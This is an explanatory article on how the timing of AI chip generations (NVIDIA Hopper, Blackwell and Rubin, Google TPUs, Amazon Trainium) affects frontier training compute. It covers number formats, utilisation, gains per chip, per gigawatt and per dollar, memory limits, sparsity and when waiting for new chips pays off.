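# How the timing of chip generations affects the compute available for frontier AI training

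## Chip generations and how training compute is counted

AI companies train their largest models on clusters, which are sets of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips linked closely enough to work on one model together. Chipmakers release a new generation of chips, built on a shared design and manufacturing process, every one to two years. A cluster usually keeps its original chips for as long as it runs, so its computing speed depends largely on when it was built.

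Suppose a company has a finished building with enough power for one large cluster. It can fill the building with today's chips now, or leave it empty for six months and install the next generation. It wants as much training compute as possible by a set date, where compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Today's chips would have six more months to run, but the new ones would work faster. The better choice depends on how much better the new chips are, how far off the date is, and whether the new chips arrive on time.

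### The generations

NVIDIA, the largest supplier, calls its AI chips GPUs (graphics processing units) after their original use. Its Hopper generation, best known for the H100 chip, dates from 2022. The next generation was Blackwell. NVIDIA says it first shipped the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, in 2024, and the GB300, a similar rack with a revised chip called Blackwell Ultra, in 2025. It launched Rubin in January 2026 and made the first revenue shipments of Rubin racks in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Rubin's launch and first revenue shipments were seven months apart, so a "release date" means little unless it is clear which event it refers to.

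NVIDIA's March 2026 roadmap schedules Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028 (TweakTown, *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'*, 2026). The 2027 date is the less certain of the two, because an analyst firm has reported that the new rack for Rubin Ultra has been delayed by a year (cited in James, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026).

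IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, on an "annual cadence" of new AI supercomputers. New chip designs are two years apart, with Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024, Rubin in 2026 and Feynman in 2028, and Ultra versions in between. The difference matters to a buyer deciding whether to wait. According to *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a data page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, the GB300 has more memory than the GB200 and is faster in 4-bit arithmetic, but its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are the same. A company that waited a year for the GB300 and then trained in 8 or 16 bits would not have gained any arithmetic speed.

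Google and Amazon design their own chips and release them on their own schedules. Google announced Ironwood, the seventh generation of its tensor processing units (TPUs), in April 2025. A year later, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, by its infrastructure chief, Vahdat, presented the eighth, the first with separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and for inference, the running of finished models (TPU 8i). That November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) added two more versions, making four new TPU systems in a year, all in the same generation. Amazon introduced Trainium3 in December 2025 (The Decoder, *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*, 2025), and Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027 (The Korea Times, *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference*, 2026). The chip that counts as the "next generation" in the six-month choice,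 and its release date, therefore depend on whose hardware a company's software runs on.

Large buyers can anticipate all of these dates. Google had worked on its eighth generation of TPUs for two years before announcing it, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026). Lead times that long allow chipmakers to publish roadmaps, so a buyer can know roughly what it would be waiting for.

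### Counting the compute of one run

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Speed is the number of such operations per second, or FLOP/s. Makers quote it in teraFLOPS (1e12 FLOP/s, a 1 followed by twelve zeros), petaFLOPS (1e15) or exaFLOPS (1e18). A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce one model, and its compute is a product of four factors:

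**compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time**

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each rated at 2e15 FLOP/s, has a combined rated speed of 2e20 FLOP/s. A training run that achieves 40% of that speed performs 8e19 FLOP every second. Over three months, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is roughly 6e26 FLOP.

The arithmetic for counting training compute is simple, but two people can get answers for the same cluster that differ by a factor of four, mostly because they use different figures for chip speed.

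A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits and calculates faster when it uses fewer bits. The BF16 format uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats round more coarsely, so a developer can use them only where the training method tolerates the rounding errors. The 2e15 in the example is the H100's speed in FP8. In BF16 the chip runs half as fast, and the same cluster performs about 3e26 FLOP in the same three months.

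On Hopper, a compute figure given without its number format is ambiguous by a factor of two, and on Rubin the ambiguity is larger. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU at 4 petaFLOPS in BF16, 17.5 in FP8 and 35 for training in FP4, so it runs more than four times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. Using Hopper's factor of two to convert Rubin figures between those two formats would give a result that is off by a factor of about 2.2.

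Chip announcements often leave out the number format. The Korea Times describes Trainium4 as having ten times the computing power of Trainium3, but in *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck quotes the head of Amazon's cloud business as giving that figure for FP4. It may not apply to a training run in FP8 or BF16.

Advertised chip speeds can also be too high for estimating training compute because they assume sparsity. Some chips can skip part of the work when a fixed share of the numbers in a calculation are zeros, and chip makers often advertise the resulting speed. Large training runs normally don't meet that condition, so estimates of training compute use the "dense" speed, which assumes no skipping. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8, with asterisks marking both as sparse speeds. *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a page from the GPU rental company Spheron, gives the dense BF16 speed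 as 989 teraFLOPS. The sparse BF16 speed is the same as the dense FP8 speed, so someone could use the correct FP8 figure by mistake.

| Speed entered for 100,000 H100s | Per chip | Result over three months at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 0.99e15 FLOP/s | 3.1e26 FLOP |
| FP8, dense | 1.98e15 FLOP/s | 6.2e26 FLOP |
| FP8, with sparsity | 3.96e15 FLOP/s | 1.2e27 FLOP |

Blackwell's advertised speed has the same problem. NVIDIA advertises 720 petaFLOPS in FP8 for the 72-GPU rack, or 10 per GPU, while SemiAnalysis puts the dense speed at 5 per GPU. NVIDIA lists dense training speeds for Rubin, so the headline numbers for the two earlier generations are inflated relative to Rubin's.

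Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a real run achieves. Chips lose the rest mainly while waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. Forum estimates of training compute usually assume 40%, which is a convention rather than a measurement of any particular run. Estimated compute is proportional to utilisation, so the FP8 example falls to 4.7e26 FLOP at 30% and rises to 7.8e26 FLOP at 50%.

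The much higher percentages that sometimes appear in product material measure something other than utilisation. Google designed the TPU 8t for more than 97% "goodput", which Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026) defines as productive computing time divided by total uptime. A chip that is busy all day at 40% of its rated speed has 100% goodput but 40% utilisation.

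The number of chips depends on what is counted as a chip. A Blackwell or Rubin GPU is one package containing two computing dies (pieces of silicon). Some forum estimates count dies, while NVIDIA's specification sheets count packages. Lockwood, who keeps online notes on supercomputer hardware, points out that NVIDIA has called the same Rubin rack both NVL144, which counts dies, and NVL72, which counts packages. Either count works in the formula as long as the speed is for the same unit.

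For a company with a building to fill, power often decides how many chips there can be. People in the industry give the size of a site in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts) for this reason. The relation is simple:

**number of chips = power of the site ÷ power per chip**

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of everything around it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, so 100,000 of them would draw up to 70 megawatts. A 2026 forum estimate puts a cluster of that size at about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, because servers and network equipment also draw power. For Rubin, NVIDIA's figure is 40,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each. At these rates, a gigawatt supports about 670,000 H100s but only 400,000 Rubin GPUs. The comparison is rough because the two figures don't cover quite the same equipment, and NVIDIA's assumes a site laid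 out to its own reference design. Still, if the company in the opening example waits, it will get fewer but faster chips.

The time in the formula is the length of the run, often about three months, whereas a cluster works for years. "As much training compute as possible by a set date" can therefore mean either the largest single run that finishes by the date or the total compute the cluster has performed by then. For a single three-month run, the company needs the better cluster to be ready three months before the date. The months when the building stood empty don't reduce that run's compute, though they do reduce the cluster's total.

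### Raw and effective compute

All the figures so far are for raw compute, the number of FLOP a run performs in a stated format. Training methods also improve, so a later run may produce a better model with the same number of operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying raw compute by the method's efficiency relative to a reference method. If a new method needs a third as many operations as the reference method to reach the same quality, a run of 6e26 raw FLOP using the new method counts as 1.8e27 effective FLOP.

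A gain of that size is plausible. According to a 2026 forum estimate based on a January 2025 research paper, models that use only an eighth of their parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) for each piece of text get about a threefold gain over models that use all of them. Such multipliers are much less certain than a chip's speed because they come from experiments on smaller models and depend on the method used for comparison and on whether there is enough training data.

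Chip timing affects the raw compute figure. If the company trains on the same day with the same method, the efficiency factor is the same for old and new chips, so it cancels out of the comparison. If waiting for new chips also delays the run, the factor no longer cancels, because the later run can use whatever the company's engineers have learned in the meantime.

### The price of a cluster and the price of a run

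The reported cost of training a model can mean either the cost of buying the cluster or the cost of the time the run used on it. A 2025 forum estimate puts a site with 100,000 H100s at about $5 billion to build, and three months of its time at about $500 million. The site therefore costs about $50,000 per chip, including the building and network, and its time costs roughly $2.30 per chip-hour. The estimate gives about 3e26 FLOP in BF16 for such a run, which agrees with the formula. Both dollar amounts are round numbers and don't come from any company's accounts, but they suggest that confusing the two costs would lead to roughly a tenfold error.

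A run of this size needs the whole site for three months. According to the same estimate, that probably means building the site, so the developer has to raise the full $5 billion rather than just the smaller sum. After the run, the developer still has the chips and can use them for smaller experiments and for serving users, though a single huge site is not ideal for serving because it is far from most users.

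The company chooses between today's chips and next year's when it spends the larger sum, and every later run on that cluster uses the same generation. But the price of a run can keep changing for years afterwards. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said customers renewing multiyear Hopper chip rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. The $500 million may therefore be too low for a company that rents the same chips today, even though they are now two generations old.

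## What a new chip generation improves

To decide whether to wait, the company with the empty building needs to know how much more computing the next generation would give it. This is the generation gain, r, which is the speed of the new chips divided by the speed of the old ones for the same number of chips, amount of power or sum of money. The value of r depends on which of these is held equal and on the number format. For the step from NVIDIA's Blackwell to Rubin, r ranges from 3.5 down to about 0.8, and at 0.8 the older chips are the better purchase.

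### Gain per chip

NVIDIA rates a Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaFLOPS in FP8 and the Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack at 5, so r is 3.5. In BF16, the ratings are 4 and 2.5 petaFLOPS, so r is only 1.6.

In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) trace the FP8 gain to three design changes. Rubin has 224 processing blocks where Blackwell has 160, a factor of 1.4. Its clock runs at 2.38 GHz instead of 1.90, a factor of 1.25. The matrix unit in each block, which does most of the arithmetic in training, handles twice as many FP8 or FP4 numbers per clock cycle, but no more BF16 numbers. Multiplying the three factors gives 3.5 for FP8. For BF16, which doesn't benefit from the doubling, the product is 1.75, slightly more than the 1.6 that follows from NVIDIA's rated BF16 speed.

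NVIDIA used Rubin's extra circuitry to speed up short number formats, which Chu and colleagues interpret as a sign that it expects most training and inference to move to 8 and 4 bits. Blackwell was about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in both FP8 and BF16. Rubin is a bigger step than that for a company that already uses the short formats, and a smaller one for a company that still trains in BF16. If a company using BF16 switches to FP8 when it buys Rubin, its speed per GPU rises sevenfold, from 2.5 to 17.5 petaFLOPS. But switching formats on its Blackwell chips would have doubled its speed anyway, so that part of the gain is not a reason to wait for Rubin.

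In FP4, the gain depends on which Blackwell chip is the baseline. Rubin's 35 petaFLOPS is 3.5 times the GB200's speed but only 2.3 times the GB300's, because the GB300 raised dense FP4 speed by 50%. NVIDIA also markets a 5x gain, which compares 10 petaFLOPS on the GB200 with 50 on Rubin. The 50 petaFLOPS figure depends on Rubin being able to skip zeros in the data as it runs, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt this will work well.

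The gain per chip is the right value for r when scarcity limits a buyer to a fixed number of chips. An H100 has one die and a Blackwell GPU has two, so the 2.5x gain per chip between them is only about 1.25x per die. Rubin GPUs also have two dies, so the gain from Blackwell to Rubin is the same per chip as per die.

Memory may also be the scarce part. It accounts for nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Rubin has as much fast memory as the GB300 and about 1.5 times as much as the GB200, so its FP8 gain per gigabyte is 3.5x over the GB300 and about 2.3x over the GB200.

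The average performance of a supplier's chips rises gradually, because old and new chips ship side by side. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined compute doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% faster than a quarter earlier.

### Gain per gigawatt

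In a finished data center, power is usually the limiting resource. Fewer of the new chips can run on the same power, so the gain per gigawatt is normally smaller than the gain per chip.

A 2026 forum estimate puts about 800,000 Blackwell dies in a gigawatt, using OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, as its example, and about 580,000 Rubin dies. Multiplying by the speed of each die gives the speed of the whole site:

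| | Dies per gigawatt | FP8 per die | FP8 per gigawatt | BF16 per die | BF16 per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 800,000 | 2.5e15 FLOP/s | 2.0e21 FLOP/s | 1.25e15 FLOP/s | 1.0e21 FLOP/s |
| Rubin | 580,000 | 8.75e15 FLOP/s | 5.1e21 FLOP/s | 2.0e15 FLOP/s | 1.16e21 FLOP/s |

The gain is about 2.5x in FP8 and 1.15x in BF16. These differ because Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, an unusually large ratio.

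The speeds per die are well supported. Each GPU has two dies, and the speeds are half of NVIDIA's dense figures for Rubin and half of the dense speed that SemiAnalysis gives for Blackwell. The number of dies per gigawatt is much less certain. The estimate assumes that a Blackwell rack draws 140 to 180 kilowatts, plus about 10% for network equipment, which gives 730,000 to 930,000 dies per gigawatt. As the number of dies rises across that range, the FP8 gain falls from 2.8x to 2.2x and the BF16 gain falls from about 1.3x to nothing. The estimate uses 140 kilowatts for a GB200 rack, so the low end of both gain ranges applies to a company whose alternative to Rubin is the GB200.

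NVIDIA gives a much higher density for Rubin, 40,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts, or 800,000 dies per gigawatt. This matches the forum estimate for Blackwell. By that count, the gain per gigawatt would equal the gain per chip, which is 3.5x in FP8 and 1.6x in BF16.

Power settings probably explain most of the disagreement over Rubin. Chu and colleagues describe two default settings, 2,300 watts per GPU for the highest performance and 1,800 watts for the best performance per watt. The higher setting raises a rack's power by 20% and its performance by much less. The forum estimate assumes 225 kilowatts per Rubin rack. If that figure assumes the higher setting, the lower one would bring the rack to about 190 kilowatts, or 2.6 kilowatts per GPU, close to NVIDIA's 2.5. Several large operators also run Blackwell chips at reduced power, so comparing Rubin at its lower setting with Blackwell at full power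 overstates the new generation's improvement.

The power ratings of the chips alone give a rough cross-check. Blackwell GPUs draw 1,000 to 1,400 watts and Rubin GPUs 1,800 to 2,300, so power per GPU grows by 1.3x to 2.3x. Dividing the gains per chip by that growth gives gains per watt of 1.5x to 2.7x in FP8 and 0.7x to 1.2x in BF16. The forum estimate's 2.5x and 1.15x are near the top of these ranges. Overall, the gain per gigawatt seems to be 2x to 3x in FP8 and close to 1x in BF16.

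For comparison, a gigawatt of H100s, calculated earlier as 670,000 chips, performs about 1.3e21 FLOP/s in FP8. Blackwell's gain over Hopper was therefore about 1.5x per gigawatt in either format. OpenAI's growth is consistent with gains of this size. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's power capacity triples in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grows about fourfold a year. This implies that better hardware contributed roughly 1.3x a year, or 1.8x over two years, averaged over all the chips OpenAI was using.

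### Gain per dollar

When money is the limit, the relevant gain is in price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI estimated that price-performance grows 1.35x a year (90% confidence interval 1.25x to 1.47x), as an input to an analysis of how long training runs should last. This compounds to about 1.8x over the two years between NVIDIA's chip designs. A newer Epoch AI estimate, used in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, is 1.49x a year since 2023 (1.36x to 1.66x), or 2.2x over two years.

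The older figure comes from a database of hardware. The newer one divides the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation, so chips that sell widely count for more. By this measure, price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips came to dominate spending. A buyer in early 2024 who relied on an annual average would have misjudged the gain from waiting six months.

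For individual chips, Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 delivers 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 2.33 times. Epoch multiplies each chip's top speed by the number of bits in the format, so the GB300's lead over the GB200 comes from being 1.5 times as fast in FP4. Its performance per dollar is about 1.3 times the GB200's, so the price Epoch uses for it must be about 13% higher. In FP8 or BF16, a dollar spent on the GB300 therefore buys about a tenth less computing than a dollar spent on the GB200.

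Old chips also get cheaper, which shrinks the gain from buying new ones. Epoch prices an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 score 5.88 and 4.38 times as high as the H100, far above any NVIDIA chip. But Epoch prices them at what Google and Amazon pay to have them made, which is less than an outside customer would pay.

Epoch's data end in 2025, before Rubin. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that owning and running a GPU, including electricity and the data centre, costs an operator $3.57 an hour for Rubin, $1.84 for the GB200 and $2.36 for the GB300. A Rubin GPU costs 1.94 times as much per hour as a GB200 GPU but does 3.5 times as much FP8 arithmetic, so it does 1.8 times as much per dollar. The forum estimate also finds a 1.8x gain, assuming that a Rubin die costs about 90% more per hour than a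 GB200 die. In BF16, the GB200 is cheaper for the same work.

| Gain from Blackwell to Rubin | FP8 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Per GPU | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Per gigawatt, with the forum estimate's chip counts | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| Per gigawatt, with NVIDIA's count for Rubin | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Per dollar, against the GB200 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Per dollar, against the GB300 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Suppose the company's building has 100 megawatts. By the forum estimate's chip counts, it can hold 40,000 Blackwell GPUs, which cost about $74,000 an hour at the GB200 rate, or 29,000 Rubin GPUs, which cost about $104,000 an hour. If the company can afford $104,000 an hour, waiting for Rubin gives it 2.5 times the FP8 speed, so r is 2.5. If it can spend only $74,000 an hour, it can run about 20,600 Rubin GPUs, which leaves almost 30% of the power unused and lowers r to 1.8.

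### From rated speed to training speed

These are all gains in rated speed. They carry over to real training runs only if the new chips achieve the same utilisation as the old ones.

MLPerf Training, the standard industry benchmark for training speed, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. In the June 2026 round, NVIDIA entered GB200 and GB300 systems, both from the Blackwell generation, but no Rubin systems, so the results can't be used to check the gains above. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems of the same size. GB300's rated speed is 1.5 times GB200's in FP4 but the same in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, so the fastest runs probably did much of their work in FP4.

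These tests are much smaller than a frontier run. The largest entries NVIDIA lists used 8,192 GPUs, and one finished its version of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, in about two minutes. A three-month run on 100,000 chips has to handle hardware failures and network congestion that may not occur in a two-minute test.

For Rubin, only NVIDIA's own claims are available. NVIDIA advertises up to four times Blackwell's training performance, and its Rubin datasheet shows a DeepSeek-R1 training job that needs a quarter as many GPUs as on eight-GPU Blackwell servers. A 4x gain exceeds the 3.5x increase in rated FP8 speed, so it would require either higher utilisation than Blackwell's or a comparison in which the two chips use different number formats.

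Rubin's specifications are some reason to expect lower utilisation instead. From the GB200 to Rubin, FP8 speed rises 3.5x, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rises only about 2.75x, and the speed of the links between the GPUs in a rack doubles. A Rubin GPU therefore has about 20% less memory bandwidth and over 40% less link speed for each FP8 operation, and chips lose time mainly by waiting for data. If utilisation fell from 40% on Blackwell to 35% on Rubin, the gain per gigawatt would shrink from 2.5x to 2.2x.

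Software should be less of a problem for Rubin than it was for Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues explain that engineers had to rewrite Hopper's kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chip) from scratch for Blackwell, whereas Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels. Developers will still have to tune them to get Rubin's full speed. Feynman is a new architecture and will need another large rewrite, so its early users may see less of its rated gain.

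### Memory and the size of a model

A count of operations also leaves out memory, which improved far more than arithmetic between Hopper and Blackwell. AI chips keep their working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the computing dies. Fast links join a group of chips into a scale-up system, which behaves almost like one chip with shared memory. The H100's scale-up system was a server of eight GPUs with 0.64 terabytes of HBM. A Blackwell rack joins 72 GPUs and has more than twenty times as much HBM, about 14 terabytes in the GB200 version and 20 in the GB300 version.

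Memory limits how large a model a company can offer users. To produce text, a system has to hold all the model's parameters and the KV cache, a stored record of the conversations in progress. If the parameters take up half the memory at 4 bits each, a terabyte of HBM can hold a trillion-parameter model. An H100 server can thus hold about 0.64 trillion parameters and a GB200 rack about 14 trillion.

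A developer can chain several systems into a pipeline, with part of the model in each. Every piece of text then has to pass through all of them in turn, which slows it down. The forum estimate works out how long the chain can get before the model becomes too slow. Let T be the time a system needs to read its whole memory once, and N the number of systems. Producing the next piece of text requires reading all the parameters, which fill half of each memory and take N × T/2. It also requires reading the part of the KV cache that belongs to the conversations passing through. Each system reads one Nth of its cache, so over the whole chain this takes another T/2:

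**time per pass = (N + 1) × T/2**

The target speed in the estimate is 80 tokens per second for each user, where a token is a short word or part of one. The estimate assumes that the model guesses ahead and produces three tokens per pass, so each pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. N + 1 can then be at most 75 milliseconds divided by T.

| Scale-up system | Memory | T | Longest pipeline | Largest model, in parameters |
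|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

The H200 is a later Hopper chip with more memory. Both it and the GB300 have a lower limit than the chips they replaced, because their memory capacity grew more than the speed at which they read memory. Rubin has a higher limit because it has as much memory as the GB300 but reads it in about a third of the time. This allows four racks to work in a chain, compared with one before.

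The Rubin inputs match NVIDIA's specification table, as reproduced by Wccftech. The table lists 20.7 terabytes of memory per rack and 288 gigabytes per GPU, which each GPU can read at 22 terabytes per second, so T is 13 milliseconds. Chu and colleagues expect the first shipments to reach only about 20 terabytes per second, which would raise T to just over 14 milliseconds but leave the longest pipeline at four racks.

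The limits in the table are upper bounds. They leave out the time for arithmetic and for moving data between racks, and storing parameters in FP8 would halve the limits. They also hold only if each layer of the model stays within one scale-up system. DeepSeek's engineers spread layers over several systems for DeepSeek-V3, but according to the forum estimate, this approach would probably not work for the largest models.

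Scale-up systems will keep growing. NVIDIA plans versions of Rubin Ultra that join 144 and 576 GPUs. The 144-GPU rack, which is reportedly running late, will have about 110 terabytes of memory, according to the forum estimate.

### Sparser models as a gain in effective compute

More memory helps training because it lets developers use a more efficient kind of model. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, while a dense model uses all its parameters. The models mentioned earlier, which use an eighth of their parameters at a time, have 8x sparsity, and a model that uses a thirtieth has 30x sparsity. (This sparsity is unrelated to the chip feature that skips zeros.) The unused parameters require almost no arithmetic, but they must still be stored in memory.

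Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token:

**compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The best balance between the two depends on sparsity. The forum estimate uses 40 training tokens per parameter for a dense model, 120 per active parameter at 8x sparsity and 240 at 30x. For the earlier example of 100,000 H100s training in FP8 for three months, or 6e26 FLOP, this gives:

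| Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Estimated gain over a dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 63 trillion | 1x |
| 8x | 0.9 trillion | 7 trillion | 110 trillion | 3x |
| 30x | 0.65 trillion | 19 trillion | 155 trillion | 6x |

The chips perform 6e26 operations in every case, but at 30x sparsity the run's effective compute is 3.6e27. None of the three models would run at a useful speed on H100 servers, which can handle at most 1.3 trillion parameters, but two GB200 racks could serve any of them. In theory, going from 8x to 30x sparsity doubles effective compute, about the same gain as Rubin brings in FP8 compute per dollar.

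The 3x and 6x figures were both read off a chart in a single research paper, and nobody outside the large AI companies knows whether either holds for runs of 6e26 FLOP. People in the same forum discussion disagree even about the best number of tokens per parameter. One argues that this number rises with the size of the run, citing a study whose largest experiments used about 3e21 FLOP, 200,000 times less than the run in the table.

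Measurements of training efficiency can also mislead. In another forum discussion, a participant described an apparent gain that disappeared by the end of training. He argued that most such gains fade as models grow, but considered mixture-of-experts one of the few exceptions.

Data may run short as well. Sparser models need more training text for the same compute, and the forum estimate assumes that about 200 trillion tokens of distinct text exist. The runs in the table use less than that, but larger ones would have to repeat their data, which makes sparsity less helpful. One future run would need 4.5 times the available text, and a guess in the forum estimate is that this shortage would reduce the expected growth in effective compute by about a third. A reasonable range for the gain from moving from 8x to 30x is probably between nothing and a factor of two.

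Even if the multipliers are right, they are little help in choosing which chips to train on. The memory limit applies to the systems that serve the finished model, so a company can train on H100s and serve on the larger Blackwell racks, as long as enough of those racks are running by the time the model is ready.

OpenAI may have released GPT-4.5 too early. According to the forum estimate, the model had about 7 trillion parameters and came out before OpenAI had enough GB200 racks. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the model's size. On eight-GPU Blackwell servers, a model that large would need a pipeline of five servers and produce at most 44 tokens per second.

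### Speed in serving users and agents

A chip generating text spends much of its time reading memory, so rated FLOP/s are a poor guide to how much better a new generation will be at generating text. The best early evidence on Rubin comes from the cloud company CoreWeave, which ran DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's results, which they had not verified, with their own measurements of Blackwell.

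Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 when each user received up to 100 tokens per second. It produced about four times as many at 200 tokens per second and more than five times as many at 300, mainly because the GB300 could barely run that fast.

The age of the software matters nearly as much as the chip. At 150 tokens per second, Rubin was about eight times cheaper per token than the GB200 with its 2025 software. By July 2026, software updates had closed much of that gap without any new chips. Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper than the GB200 with the newer software at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and three times cheaper at 200.

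Some advertised gains are larger still. NVIDIA says that a GB300 (Blackwell) rack can run up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as an H200 (Hopper) server, although Blackwell's FP8 performance per gigawatt is only about 1.5 times Hopper's. NVIDIA also claims that Rubin produces up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agentic coding, based on its own preview result.

Agents are models that work through long tasks in many steps, and their KV cache grows as they go. SemiAnalysis describes how long conversations fill the HBM and force the system to move part of the cache to slower memory. A system with enough fast memory avoids the resulting delay, so its advantage on this kind of work can be many times its advantage in arithmetic. But a figure that begins with "up to" is the best case, so a buyer should not use it as r.

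The industry-wide gains are in the same direction but much smaller. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6x. Capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power therefore rose about 1.8x. Faster memory and larger scale-up systems in new chip generations probably account for part of that increase, and better software for another part.

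Inference gains also matter for training, because a growing part of training consists of generating text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeeded, and generating those attempts is inference. For that part of a training run, a new chip generation may bring a larger gain than the increase in FP8 speed.

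## When it pays to wait if chips improve smoothly

Once the company with the empty building has a value for r, it still has to weigh the faster chips against the months it would lose by waiting. This is easiest to work out if chips improve slightly every day. Real chips improve in jumps, which can change the answer, but the smooth version shows what the trade-off depends on.

### A job of fixed size

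In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when a researcher with a fixed budget should buy a computer for a long calculation. Their paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound. They assume that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a common form of Moore's law, and that the researcher buys one computer and never upgrades it.

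Let N be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today, and s the number of months the researcher waits. The new computer is then 2^(s/18) times as fast, so:

**finishing time = s + N ÷ 2^(s/18)**

Each extra month of waiting takes about 3.85% off the running time. If the job would run for 10 months, that saves less than half a month, so the job finishes later than it would have without the extra wait. If it would run for 50 months, the saving is almost two months. The time saved equals the extra month of waiting when the running time is 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

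A job that takes less than 26 months on today's computers should therefore start now. For a longer job, the researcher should wait until new computers are fast enough to finish it in 26 months, which takes:

**best wait = 26 × ln(N ÷ 26)**

Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months if it started immediately. It finishes soonest if it starts after a 12-month wait, on a new computer that is about 1.6 times as fast. The job then takes 26 months, so it finishes after 38 months in total, about 3.25 months earlier than without the wait.

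| Job length on today's computer | Best wait | Running time after the wait | Total | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 26 months | 0 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 41.2 months | 12 | 26 | 38 | 3 |
| 60 months | 22 | 26 | 48 | 12 |
| 120 months | 40 | 26 | 66 | 54 |

Waiting saves little time on jobs just above the threshold and a lot on very long ones. Doubling a job from 60 to 120 months at current speeds adds only 18 months to the total waiting and computing time, because computer speed doubles in those 18 months.

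A researcher can also wait too long. If a job would take 40 months when started now, the best wait is about 11 months, and the job finishes after about 37 months, including the wait. A researcher who waits 25 months finishes after 40 months, no sooner than one who started immediately.

Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, derived the same threshold by imagining a race between two research groups. One starts immediately on the fastest computer available, and the other waits for a faster one. The group that starts first wins if its calculation takes less than 2.17 years. Frenkel called the calculation very oversimplified and warned that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

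### A fixed deadline

Unlike these researchers, who have a set amount of computing to finish, an AI developer usually wants the largest possible training run by a certain date. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) analyzed this case for Epoch AI in *The longest training run*.

Let T be the deadline and S the date when the developer buys its chips and starts training. H(S) is the price-performance of the chips on sale at that date. The developer uses the chips until the deadline, so:

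**compute per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)**

A later start raises H(S) but shortens the run. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, the effect of a small delay is:

**change in compute per dollar = H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1]**

Waiting slightly longer increases the run's total compute if more than 1/g remains before the deadline, and reduces it if less remains. The best run length is therefore 1/g. The developer should wait until that much time is left, or start immediately if the deadline is already closer.

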